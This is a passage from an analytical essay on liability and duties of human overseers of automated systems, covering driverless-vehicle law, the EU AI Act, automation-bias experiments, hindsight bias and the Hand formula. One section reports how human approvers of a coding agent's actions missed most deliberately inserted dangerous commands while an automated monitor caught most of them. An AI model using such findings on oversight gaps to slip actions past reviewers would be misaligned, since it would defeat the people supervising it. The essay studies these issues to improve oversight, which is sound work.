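Section 1f lists her duties. When the vehicle proposes an alternative manoeuvre, she must assess it and approve it if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. She must deactivate the driving function *unverzüglich* (without undue delay) when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. She must also evaluate signals about the equipment's condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle enters a minimal-risk state, normally by stopping somewhere safe.

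The duty to deactivate is an obligation of means, although the clear signal and simple action make it resemble an obligation of result. The supervisor must act *unverzüglich*, which German civil law defines as "without culpable delay", and a supervisor who faints at her desk has not delayed culpably. The duty is also limited to what the vehicle reports. She does not have to watch the road for hours in case the vehicle misses something, which is the task the Uber driver failed to do.

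Victims can still claim compensation if the vehicle did not recognise its own error, because German law already makes the vehicle's keeper, normally the person or company that runs it, liable for injuries without fault, except in cases of force majeure. The keeper also has to arrange for the supervisor's tasks to be carried out and insure the supervisor against liability. Anyone who sues the supervisor personally under the general rules has to prove that the supervisor was at fault.

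Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in protecting the person in the car. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who could take control while it drives itself. Under section 47, she does not commit an offence because of the way the vehicle drives, for example if it runs a red light. She keeps other responsibilities, such as making sure the vehicle is insured.

Her immunity depends on a "transition demand", a warning that she must take over. The vehicle has to give her enough time to prepare, and when that time ends she has a driver's responsibilities again. A warning 1.2 seconds before an impact could hardly give her enough. She can take her attention off the road, but she has to remain able to respond to a transition demand.

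The Act moves responsibility for the driving to firms. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test of driving itself safely and legally. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Regulations will set out the details of the operator's duties, and in 2025 the government was aiming to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates victims for damage that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

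The two countries protect the individual in different ways, but both tie her main task to a signal she can notice, and both let the victim claim from someone else. Under the AI Act, overseers should instead be able to spot anomalies for themselves, which is much harder than answering an alarm, and compensation is left to other laws. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because legislators can describe a road vehicle's task far more precisely than that of every high-risk AI system. It is harder to justify giving a passenger hit by a driverless bus a simpler claim than a patient harmed on a ward.

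The table sorts the main duties. "Capability" means that the system must be able to do something, or let a person do something, regardless of what happens on a particular occasion.

| Who | Duty | Effort or result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively | Result about capability, with no fixed threshold |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Disputed; information at least, and measures that work according to Laux and Ruschemeier |
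| Deployer of a remote biometric system | Act on a match only after two people have separately confirmed it | Result about the procedure, with exceptions |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Result, with some latitude about what is necessary |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions and monitor the system | Effort |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Keep logs, and report serious incidents once identified | Result |
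| Employed overseer | No separate duty in Articles 14 and 26; contract and national law apply | Usually effort |
| Manufacturer, including an AI provider | Supply a product that is not defective | Result, with limited defences |
| German technical supervisor | Respond to the vehicle's signals | Effort |
| German vehicle keeper | Compensate people whom the vehicle injures | Result, except for force majeure |
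| British user-in-charge | Take over after a transition demand | No criminal liability for the driving before then; a driver's duties afterwards |
| British self-driving entity | Keep the vehicle able to drive safely and legally | Result about capability |

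## How each kind of duty affects overseers and those who judge them

The kind of duty people owe also affects how they behave. Supporters of obligations of result think an overseer stays alert only if she has to answer for what happens. Critics of these obligations expect her to become frightened, stop the system needlessly and hide her mistakes. Critics of obligations of means complain that people tick boxes and stop thinking. Lawyers in France made similar claims before the courts moved away from an obligation of result for employers. Psychologists have tested some of these claims, though seldom on people who oversee machines for a living.

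### Accountability and automation bias

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the American psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment. Students managed a simulated flight with help from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission errors (missing a problem because the computer did not announce it) and fewer commission errors (following the computer's advice when better information contradicted it).

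In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how common these errors are in a task of this sort. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on six others. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although they knew their gauges were always accurate.

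The students relied on the computer too much even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. This is discouraging for any rule that only tries to make overseers aware of automation bias. But the students with the computer also got more events right overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, and a hospital might reasonably accept some new mistakes in exchange for fewer overall.

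Professionals responded less to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios, and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Most professionals may already expect to answer for their work, so an experimenter's reminder may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this does not show that the feeling made them careful, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

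Two smaller experiments gave mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) studied 40 people working alongside an AI agent. Accountable people shared more resources and scored worse, while their AI partners scored better. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, reports significant effects on three of eleven measures, but the combined score of person and agent did not change significantly.

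These experiments do not closely resemble the hospital technician's job. Skitka's simulated flights took 67 minutes in total, whereas the technician works 250 shifts a year, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Participants who were held accountable generally had to explain themselves afterwards, and none had to pay for an injury. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the answerability that Baum and colleagues defend than for an obligation of result.

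### Judging the method or the outcome

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people expect others to judge how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where only the result counts. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis, combines nine laboratory experiments that compared the two. Tasks included predicting how job applicants would perform, negotiating a sales contract and thinking up new products. Overall, participants under process accountability did about as well as those under outcome accountability.

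The average may obscure a difference between complex and simple tasks. In six experiments with complex tasks, people held accountable for outcomes did better than those held accountable for their method, by about half a standard deviation. In three experiments with simple tasks, the people accountable for their method did better, by nearly one standard deviation.

Several problems make this pattern uncertain. Results still varied enormously among the complex tasks and among the simple ones. The raters gave inventing new products the lowest possible score for complexity, which is debatable, and moving that experiment to the complex group would leave only two simple tasks. The meta-analysis also reports 1,080 participants, but its listed group sizes add up to 1,362, apparently because it gives the same group sizes for two unrelated experiments.

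*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), one of the seven articles that the meta-analysis draws on, offers a possible explanation. Having to justify a method makes people more analytical, and they weigh each clue carefully. This helps when each clue counts separately, but not when clues have to be read together. For example, a technician may understand a cart's speed and its load but not notice that a turn is dangerous only when the cart is fast and loaded and the floor is wet.

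Chance also matters. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) criticizes most earlier studies for using stable tasks, in which a good method reliably produces a good result. It instead tested people in a forecasting tournament, where luck plays a larger part, and found that those who answered for their accuracy outperformed those who answered for their method. Oversight is probably more like forecasting than like a stable task.

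These findings seem to conflict with the idea that an overseer should owe results on simple tasks but owe only care on difficult ones, partly because lawyers and psychologists use different terms. A duty to read 100 log entries is an obligation of result in law, but a psychologist would call it process accountability, because nobody judges the overseer by what happens to the carts. For simple steps like this, the evidence and the legal tests lead to the same conclusion.

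The experiments suggest that an overseer might get better at noticing a slow drift if her manager judged her by how many problems she caught. But the participants were held accountable for a score over many decisions, not for the cost of one accident. A hospital can give its technician such a score and discuss it with her without making her liable for each problem she misses.

The meta-analysis covers only how well people performed, not fear, concealment or needless interventions, so it cannot settle the main complaint about obligations of result. Theory still gives a good reason to expect needless interventions. Suppose a collision costs £10,000 and stopping a cart costs £100 in delays. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above 1%. But a technician who answers for collisions and never for delays has a reason to stop the cart even when the chance is 0.01%. Her manager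 could correct this by counting unnecessary stops too. Concealment is harder to correct, because a technician who expects blame for a near miss that only she saw can choose not to report it.

### People who oversee current AI

More recent experiments suggest that over-reliance can be a sensible response to how an employer rewards people. Suppose a worker earns £1 for each correct answer, and the AI is right 95% of the time. If she accepts 60 of its answers an hour, she earns £57. If checking raises her accuracy to 98% but halves her speed, she earns £29.40. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance partly to misaligned incentives of this general kind. In its experiment with 180 participants, dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance, but static ones led people to game the scheme.

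*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy did not make raters more accurate overall when they checked material with AI assistance. What the AI showed them seems to have mattered more. When the AI was wrong and displayed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, a rater's odds of answering correctly were less than half the odds without any help. A rater who would be right 70% of the time alone would then be right about 52% of the time. When the AI was wrong but displayed only its verdict, or evidence without a verdict, the loss was smaller and not statistically significant.

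*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closest to the work of overseeing an AI agent. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked, and asked how confident they were. Participants were often very confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

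This supports the complaint about box-ticking, since a manager who asked only whether the participants had run checks would have been satisfied. But it also weakens the case for frightening overseers into vigilance, because these participants thought they had already checked properly. The threat of liability might have made them run more checks, but it would not have helped them choose the right ones.

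The experiment did not compare different duties, and nobody faced consequences like those of a real failure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled research on oversight for mostly using artificial verification tasks and indirect measures of success. The evidence therefore falls well short of showing whether strict personal liability makes professional overseers safer or more dangerous.

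### The same precautions before and after a flood

The effect of a duty also depends on the people who apply it. A court is supposed to judge a defendant's care by what she could have known beforehand, but it hears the case only after something has gone wrong. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether this timing changes the verdict.

Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat might jam under the bridge and flood the properties upstream. An operator who could prevent this by raising the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Six witnesses discussed matters such as past water levels and how often boats broke loose. The students learned that hiring an operator was reasonable only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

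One group of students acted as a planning committee, and 24% of them (6 of 25) chose to hire the operator. The other groups heard almost the same evidence presented as a trial. In the trial, the city had not hired anyone, a barge had jammed under the bridge and a bakery had flooded. Of these students, 57% (29 of 51) held the city liable. About half of them had also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made no detectable difference, since 56% of those who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of those who did not.

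The experiment has limits, several of which Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The students decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Students who reached the same decision gave similar probabilities whether or not they knew about the flood, so some may have decided first and then picked a probability to match. The committee may even have been the biased group, if people underestimate the chance of disasters that have not yet happened. That would not help a defendant much, because a defendant also has to decide beforehand.

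Hindsight can therefore turn an obligation of means into an obligation of result in practice. The city owed only reasonable care, and three-quarters of the people who judged the risk in advance thought this did not require an operator. Most of those who judged it after the flood thought it did. If every judge reacted like this, a careful defendant would lose whenever harm occurred. The technician has the same problem when the hospital replays her shift, because everyone watching the recording already knows which screen to look at.

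Some writers think the concern about hindsight goes too far. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* accepts that knowing the outcome makes it seem more predictable and the person who caused it seem careless. But *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be real evidence about the quality of a decision. Suppose one technician in ten is careless, and a careless technician has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, while a careful one has a 1% chance. If a technician has an accident and we know nothing else about her, the chance that she is careless rises from 10% to about 36%.

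So it is rational to examine someone's conduct more closely after an accident, though in this example she is still more likely to be careful than careless. The argument is also much weaker once the court knows exactly what she did. In the Duluth case, nobody disputed which precautions the city had taken, so the flood provided no evidence about its conduct.

Kamin and Rachlinski expect potential defendants to respond to hindsight by spending too much on safety. Their figures do not quite support this for an organisation that only has to pay for the damage. If the true chance of a flood is 5% a year, floods cost an average of $50,000 a year, so even a city that lost every lawsuit would save money by not hiring a $100,000 operator. Overspending is more likely if a conspicuous precaution would also help the city win lawsuits about floods it failed to prevent, or if losing would hurt the decision-maker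 more than paying for the damage would, as it might if it ended the technician's career.

### Radiologists who overruled a correct warning

In a 2025 mock-juror experiment, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the radiology software company AZmed, reports that 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable when an AI system had also missed the brain bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

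Some of this difference is reasonable. A flag is a warning, and a radiologist who dismisses it should have a reason. But the participants knew that this flag was right, which the radiologist did not. When the researchers told them that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had missed the bleed, giving participants its error rate lowered the share from a half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The error rates gave people a concrete reason to see the decision as difficult, which the Duluth judge's warning did not.

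A court also never hears about the warnings that an overseer was right to dismiss. Suppose an AI flags 200 scans a year, and half of the flags are false alarms. The radiologist correctly dismisses 95 of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses five real bleeds. Only those five of her 100 dismissals can lead to a claim for a missed bleed. If she expects jurors to treat her as these participants did, her safest policy is to agree with every flag. Her patients would then undergo more unnecessary tests, and the hospital would no longer get an independent opinion.

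Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the scan had been read twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but should reduce liability, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the reduced liability.

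The participants applied something like an obligation of means, because they gave the radiologist credit for extra effort that had failed. That is encouraging for careful overseers, but the credit depended on a visible procedure. The experiment measured verdicts and did not test whether a second reading catches more bleeds. If it catches very few, radiologists will spend hours on it mainly to protect themselves in court. These studies also used short written cases and American lay people, so they may be a poor guide to countries where professional judges decide such claims.

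### Careful firms and the harm left over

Even if courts judged care perfectly, economists would have another objection to liability based on fault. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect accident losses. Under a fault rule, a hospital has a good reason to take due care, because doing so frees it from liability. But some accidents happen anyway, and the hospital does not pay for those. Each cart therefore seems cheaper to the hospital than it really is, so the hospital may use too many.

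Suppose each cart still causes £3,000 worth of injuries a year, even when run with due care. The first ten carts replace the longest journeys and save the most money.

| Carts | Yearly saving per cart, after the cost of due care | Yearly injuries per cart | Overall gain or loss per cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | £10,000 | £3,000 | £7,000 gain |
| Next ten | £5,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 gain |
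| Last ten | £1,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 loss |

Under a fault rule, the hospital runs all 30 carts because each one saves it money. Under strict liability, it has to pay for the injuries, so it runs only 20. The last ten carts save £10,000 but cause £30,000 worth of injuries, so strict liability leaves everyone £20,000 better off in total.

Courts tend to ask how someone carried out an activity, not how much of it they did, though in theory a court could call it careless to run 30 carts. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of driving, where a court will ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether her journey was worth the risk it created. The problem could be worse with AI agents, since starting another thousand copies may cost a firm very little.

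To simplify the comparison, Shavell assumed that both sides are risk neutral, meaning that they treat a 1% chance of losing £1 million as equivalent to losing £10,000. That is roughly true of an insured hospital but far from true of a technician earning £30,000 a year. He also assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run, and he ignored who ends up richer or poorer. Strict liability would bring more claims, but each would be cheaper to decide because nobody would have to argue about care, so it is hard to know which rule costs more to administer.

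American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should not require the activity to be uncommon. This matters for AI because some lawyers expect strict liability to be temporary. In a review on the legal site Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof agrees with the law professor Bryan Choi that strict liability is the better rule for AI developers in the near term. Choi expects courts to have to consider a negligence standard once AI is part of everyday life. But if the concern is that careful firms use a system too much, it remains when the system becomes common, since a hundred hospitals that each have ten carts too many cause a hundred times as much excess harm as one such hospital.

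### Making the manufacturer pay for what remains

Strict liability for the hospital gives the manufacturer only an indirect reason to build safer carts, through the hospital's buying decisions. It can also leave victims with too little reason to be careful, unless the law reduces their compensation when they are careless. To deal with this, Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose in *Liability for robots II* that operators and victims bear the losses from their own negligence, and that the manufacturer pays if nobody was negligent.

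This "manufacturer residual liability" goes further than the EU's new product liability rules because the manufacturer bears the remaining losses even if the robot had no defect or malfunction (Parisi, *Liability or No Liability?*). If the cart's left turn stayed unexplained and neither the hospital nor the visitor had been careless, the visitor could claim from the manufacturer without proving anything about the cart's design.

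Guerra and colleagues expect the rule to affect behaviour in stages. Operators are careful because they would be liable for negligence. Manufacturers invest in safety research because they pay for the accidents that careful operators cannot prevent. Safer robots then become cheaper and drive unsafe ones off the market. Finally, manufacturers pass some of the cost of their liability on to operators, which gives operators a reason not to overuse their robots. In the cart example, a manufacturer that expected to pay £3,000 per cart each year would add that to the yearly rent, and the hospital would rent only 20.

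This last stage works only if the price depends on use. A manufacturer that charged a single fee for software to run any number of carts could include its expected liability in the fee, but the hospital would still pay nothing more for an extra cart. Charging per cart journey would solve this problem, and many AI services already charge by use. The manufacturer must also be able to estimate the risk, which is difficult if it cannot see how hospitals use the carts.

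The combined rule still depends on an obligation of means, so it also requires courts to distinguish careful operators from careless ones, which hindsight makes harder. If courts wrongly blamed the hospital in a third of the accidents that it could not reasonably have prevented, the manufacturer would pay for only two-thirds of them. The manufacturer would then have less reason to invest in safety, and the hospital might adopt elaborate procedures meant to impress a judge.

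### The case against strict liability for firms

The most common objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful inventions. Diamantis (2025) makes this objection in *Reasonable AI* and adds that strict liability puts domestic firms at a disadvantage in the international technology race. In Jotwell, Crootof accepts that innovation is a valid concern, but replies that the public bears the cost if AI producers do not pay for the harm they cause and nobody else compensates the victims. Her reply is persuasive against a general plea for leniency, because a product that cannot cover the cost of the injuries it causes may not be worth having.

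The objection is stronger when the law treats the new technology more harshly than the old one. Suppose human porters, despite taking care, cause £5,000 of injuries a year on a route where a cart would cause £3,000. If the hospital must pay for injuries caused by carts but not for those caused by careful porters, it may keep the porters even though they are more dangerous. The law could avoid this by making the hospital liable for both, but few legislators would welcome that.

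Diamantis proposes a negligence standard that compares an AI system with all the humans and machines that do the same job. The system would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the group's average. Suppose porters injure four people per 100,000 journeys and carts injure two on average. If they share the journeys equally, the combined rate is three, so a cart model with a rate of 2.5 would meet the standard. Once carts make 90% of the journeys, the combined rate falls to 2.2 and the same model would fail.

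The standard has the advantage of rising as technology improves, and hindsight is less likely to distort an accident rate over many journeys than a judgement about one accident. But a firm whose system had an accident rate just below the average would owe nothing to the people the system injured, even if a cheap repair could have prevented most of the injuries. The firm would also have no reason to limit how much it used the system, which is Shavell's original problem.

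Strict liability also fails to deter firms that cannot pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, includes this and the chance that nobody will sue among the factors in choosing between liability and regulation. Suppose a start-up with £1 million in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing £20 million of damage. The expected damage is £200,000 a year, but the firm can lose only its £1 million, so its own expected loss is £10,000. It will not pay £50,000 for a safeguard that would remove the danger, although the safeguard is worth four times its price.

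A fault rule would not solve the problem in this example, because the firm would still risk only £10,000 by leaving the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer inspected the firm and charged less for safer systems. Otherwise a regulator would have to require the safeguard before the system went into use. The regulator would need to know enough about the technology to choose the right safeguard, and the firm will often know more.

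## Setting and proving a standard of reasonable effort

A regulator choosing a safeguard and a judge deciding whether someone was careless both need to know how much effort is enough. Belgian law requires the care of a prudent and reasonable person, but that standard does not specify how many minutes an overseer should spend on each decision. Judges can look at what an ordinary sensible person would do, what a competent professional would do, what most people in the trade do, what a technical standard prescribes, or what people achieve in tests. None of these measures is reliable on its own.

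### Ordinary people and competent professionals

The standard of the ordinary prudent person works well for conduct that everyone understands. Anyone can see without training that the hospital technician should not watch films on shift. But most people have never overseen an AI system and could not say whether she should have worried when a cart took a corner slightly late.

Ordinary people may have poor instincts about when to trust a machine. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although it had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. A standard based on what ordinary people do would excuse almost any over-reliance on a machine. A judge can correctly reply that the prudent person is an ideal, not an average, but must then base that ideal on something other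 than ordinary behaviour.

English courts judge professionals by a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*. Under it, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The test works fairly well for a radiologist reading scans, but people who oversee delivery carts or AI agents have no comparable profession with exams and decades of shared experience. Even the radiologist's training is mostly about scans, so she may read them very well and still have little idea when the AI she oversees is likely to fail.

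### Common practice can be careless

The classic warning against relying on common practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by the American judge Learned Hand. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the forecasts because the radios they had bought themselves were not working.

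Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave the crew warnings they could get no other way.

Developers who use AI coding agents may be a modern example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue". If common practice set the standard, clicking "approve" without reading would be reasonable care.

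The 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

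Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Developers probably take more care with their own code, but they would have to take far more for the common practice to count as careful. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem willing to scrutinise a proposal when it is worth reading.

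### Technical standards and measured performance

An advantage of a technical standard is that people can read it before an accident happens. Htin wants courts to treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. He cites a Texas law that protects AI developers from liability if they follow a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or a similar framework.

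Complying with a standard may not prove reasonable effort, because the standard may deal with a different danger from the one that caused the harm. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a statute on ships' radios covered transmitters, which crews use to call for help. Judge Learned Hand held that it had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver to hear forecasts. Similarly, a standard that requires a stop button does not settle how many automated carts one person can watch. Full protection for anyone who complies is also hard to reconcile with Hand's reasoning, since a committee drawn from a trade can be as slow to adopt new precautions as the trade itself.

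Measuring how well people perform is the best way to avoid demanding the impossible of them. If trained people with enough time catch 70% of errors, it is unfair to require 95%. However, results depend on the test conditions. People refuse only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. That is a reason to send them fewer requests, and it would be absurd to make 5% the standard of care for later ones. Otherwise a deployer could exhaust its staff, test them, and use the result to argue that nobody can do better. The useful test measures trained people under conditions that a careful deployer would provide.

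### When a better tool raises the standard

Cheap radios raised the standard of care for tug owners, and automated checks may do the same for firms that use AI agents. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 89.6%. A firm that relied on tired developers when such a check was available at no extra charge would be in much the same position as the tugs' owner. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

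In Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, the legal scholar Amelie Sophie Berz argues that English negligence law does not always require careful people to use an AI that does better than people. She imagines a patient who complains that her doctor should have used an AI system that would have spotted an early cancer, or should have followed its diagnosis. The patient has to prove that the doctor acted unreasonably. This is hard because the doctor may not know how often the system errs on patients like hers, since its makers may have tested it on a different population. The doctor also has to compare the system's accuracy with her own, which she can seldom measure.

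Suppose a system finds 92% of tumours in trials and the average doctor finds 88%. At one hospital with older scanners, the system might find only 85%, while an experienced specialist there finds 93%. If she deferred to the system because it is better on average, she would miss more tumours.

Berz thinks that a duty to use a system requires information about its data and limits beforehand, and that a duty to follow a particular output usually requires some explanation of that output. She also wants public bodies such as NICE, which issues guidance for British medicine, to decide when a device is safe enough to be mandatory, since they have resources a single doctor lacks.

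Her argument is persuasive when the system's advantage is small and the defendant is an individual. It is weaker when the difference is as wide as 89% against 13.6%, because local conditions would have to be extraordinary to reverse it. It is also weaker against a hospital, which can run the system on its own old scans and fill both gaps. The demand for explanations may also be too strong, since the tug masters did not need to understand meteorology to benefit from a forecast.

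Explanations can even do harm. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians. Those who received wrong recommendations with simple explanations chose treatments less accurately.

People can also have a duty to use a tool without having to follow its recommendations. The tug owner had to make sure that his captains could hear the weather forecast, but the captains still had to decide whether to take shelter. Similarly, a hospital might have a duty to use an AI system for a second look at patients' scans, even if its radiologists remain free to disagree with the system's findings.

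### The Learned Hand formula

We can't tell from any of these yardsticks whether a further precaution is worth its cost. Hand proposed a way to decide this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 several barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Her attendant, known as a bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody noticed the leak, and she sank with her cargo of flour.

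Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner must take precautions when B is less than P × L. If there is a 1% chance of losing €100,000, P × L is €1,000. Reasonable care then includes a precaution that removes the risk for €600, but not one that costs €1,500.

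Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. But he added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. An overseer also has to eat and sleep, and the formula allows for this because constant attendance is a heavy burden.

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that economists now use a somewhat different test from Hand's own. Two of the modern refinements matter for oversight. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, explains that P should be the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of harm, because few precautions remove a risk completely. The Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of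 Liability in Accident Law* stresses that a court should judge each extra step separately. Its example is a roof with an expected fire loss of $100. One coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and cuts the expected loss to $10. A second coat costs another $30 but saves only the remaining $10, so it isn't worth adding, even though the two coats together cost $60 and save $100.

The burden of a precaution has to include any harm it does. Perry (2024) complains that courts and scholars have mostly ignored such side effects. In his example, slowing a bus that runs from a station to a hospital from 50 to 30 miles an hour costs $50 and reduces the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. But some passengers may need urgent treatment, and the delay could harm them, so the burden may be more than $50. Similarly, a technician who halts every cart at the slightest doubt may delay medicines.

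*Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* argues that judges do not really use the formula. It reports that even Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two American judges who champion the formula, have never managed to decide a question of negligence with it. The formula therefore describes the law poorly, and French and Belgian judges have no obligation to use it. It is more useful to a deployer planning its staffing, because the deployer knows its own wages and can measure its own error rates.

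Under the formula, many tiny burdens can also outweigh one person's serious loss. Suppose a check would delay 100,000 customers, at a cost of ten cents each (€10,000 in total), and would spare one customer with unusual records an expected loss of €8,000. On the usual reading, the firm may skip the check. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. No customer's ten-cent burden outweighs the €8,000 loss, so the firm would have to run the check. This seems fairer when a system's errors fall repeatedly on the same few people.

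### A queue of 200 decisions

Suppose an AI system decides 200 insurance claims a day and gets six of them wrong. Each error that a human reviewer misses costs somebody €500, and reviewers cost €40 an hour. In tests, reviewers catch 40% of the errors if they spend one minute on each decision, 70% if they spend three minutes, and 85% if they spend ten.

| Minutes per decision | Staff cost per day | Errors missed per day | Loss from missed errors | Total cost |
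|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | 6 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| 1 | €133 | 3.6 | €1,800 | €1,933 |
| 3 | €400 | 1.8 | €900 | €1,300 |
| 10 | €1,333 | 0.9 | €450 | €1,783 |

Increasing review from one minute to three costs about €267 and prevents €900 of losses, so reasonable care requires it. Increasing it from three minutes to ten costs about €933 more and prevents only another €450, so reasonable care does not require that. Of these options, three minutes is the standard. A court that looked only at totals could easily set the standard at ten minutes, because ten minutes of review costs €1,333 and prevents €2,550 of losses.

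The answer doesn't require a precise figure for the loss, because three minutes remains the best of these options as long as a missed error costs between about €150 and €1,040. If a missed error costs more, as many medical errors do, the standard becomes ten minutes. A reviewer who meets the three-minute standard will still miss nearly two errors a day without being careless.

However, 200 decisions at three minutes each take ten hours, and one person can review only 160 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If she leaves the other 40 unread, she will miss 2.64 errors a day on average instead of 1.8, which adds €420 to the daily losses. The deployer could avoid that by paying €80 for two more hours of review. Under Hand's formula, the deployer is therefore the careless party and must add staff or cut the load.

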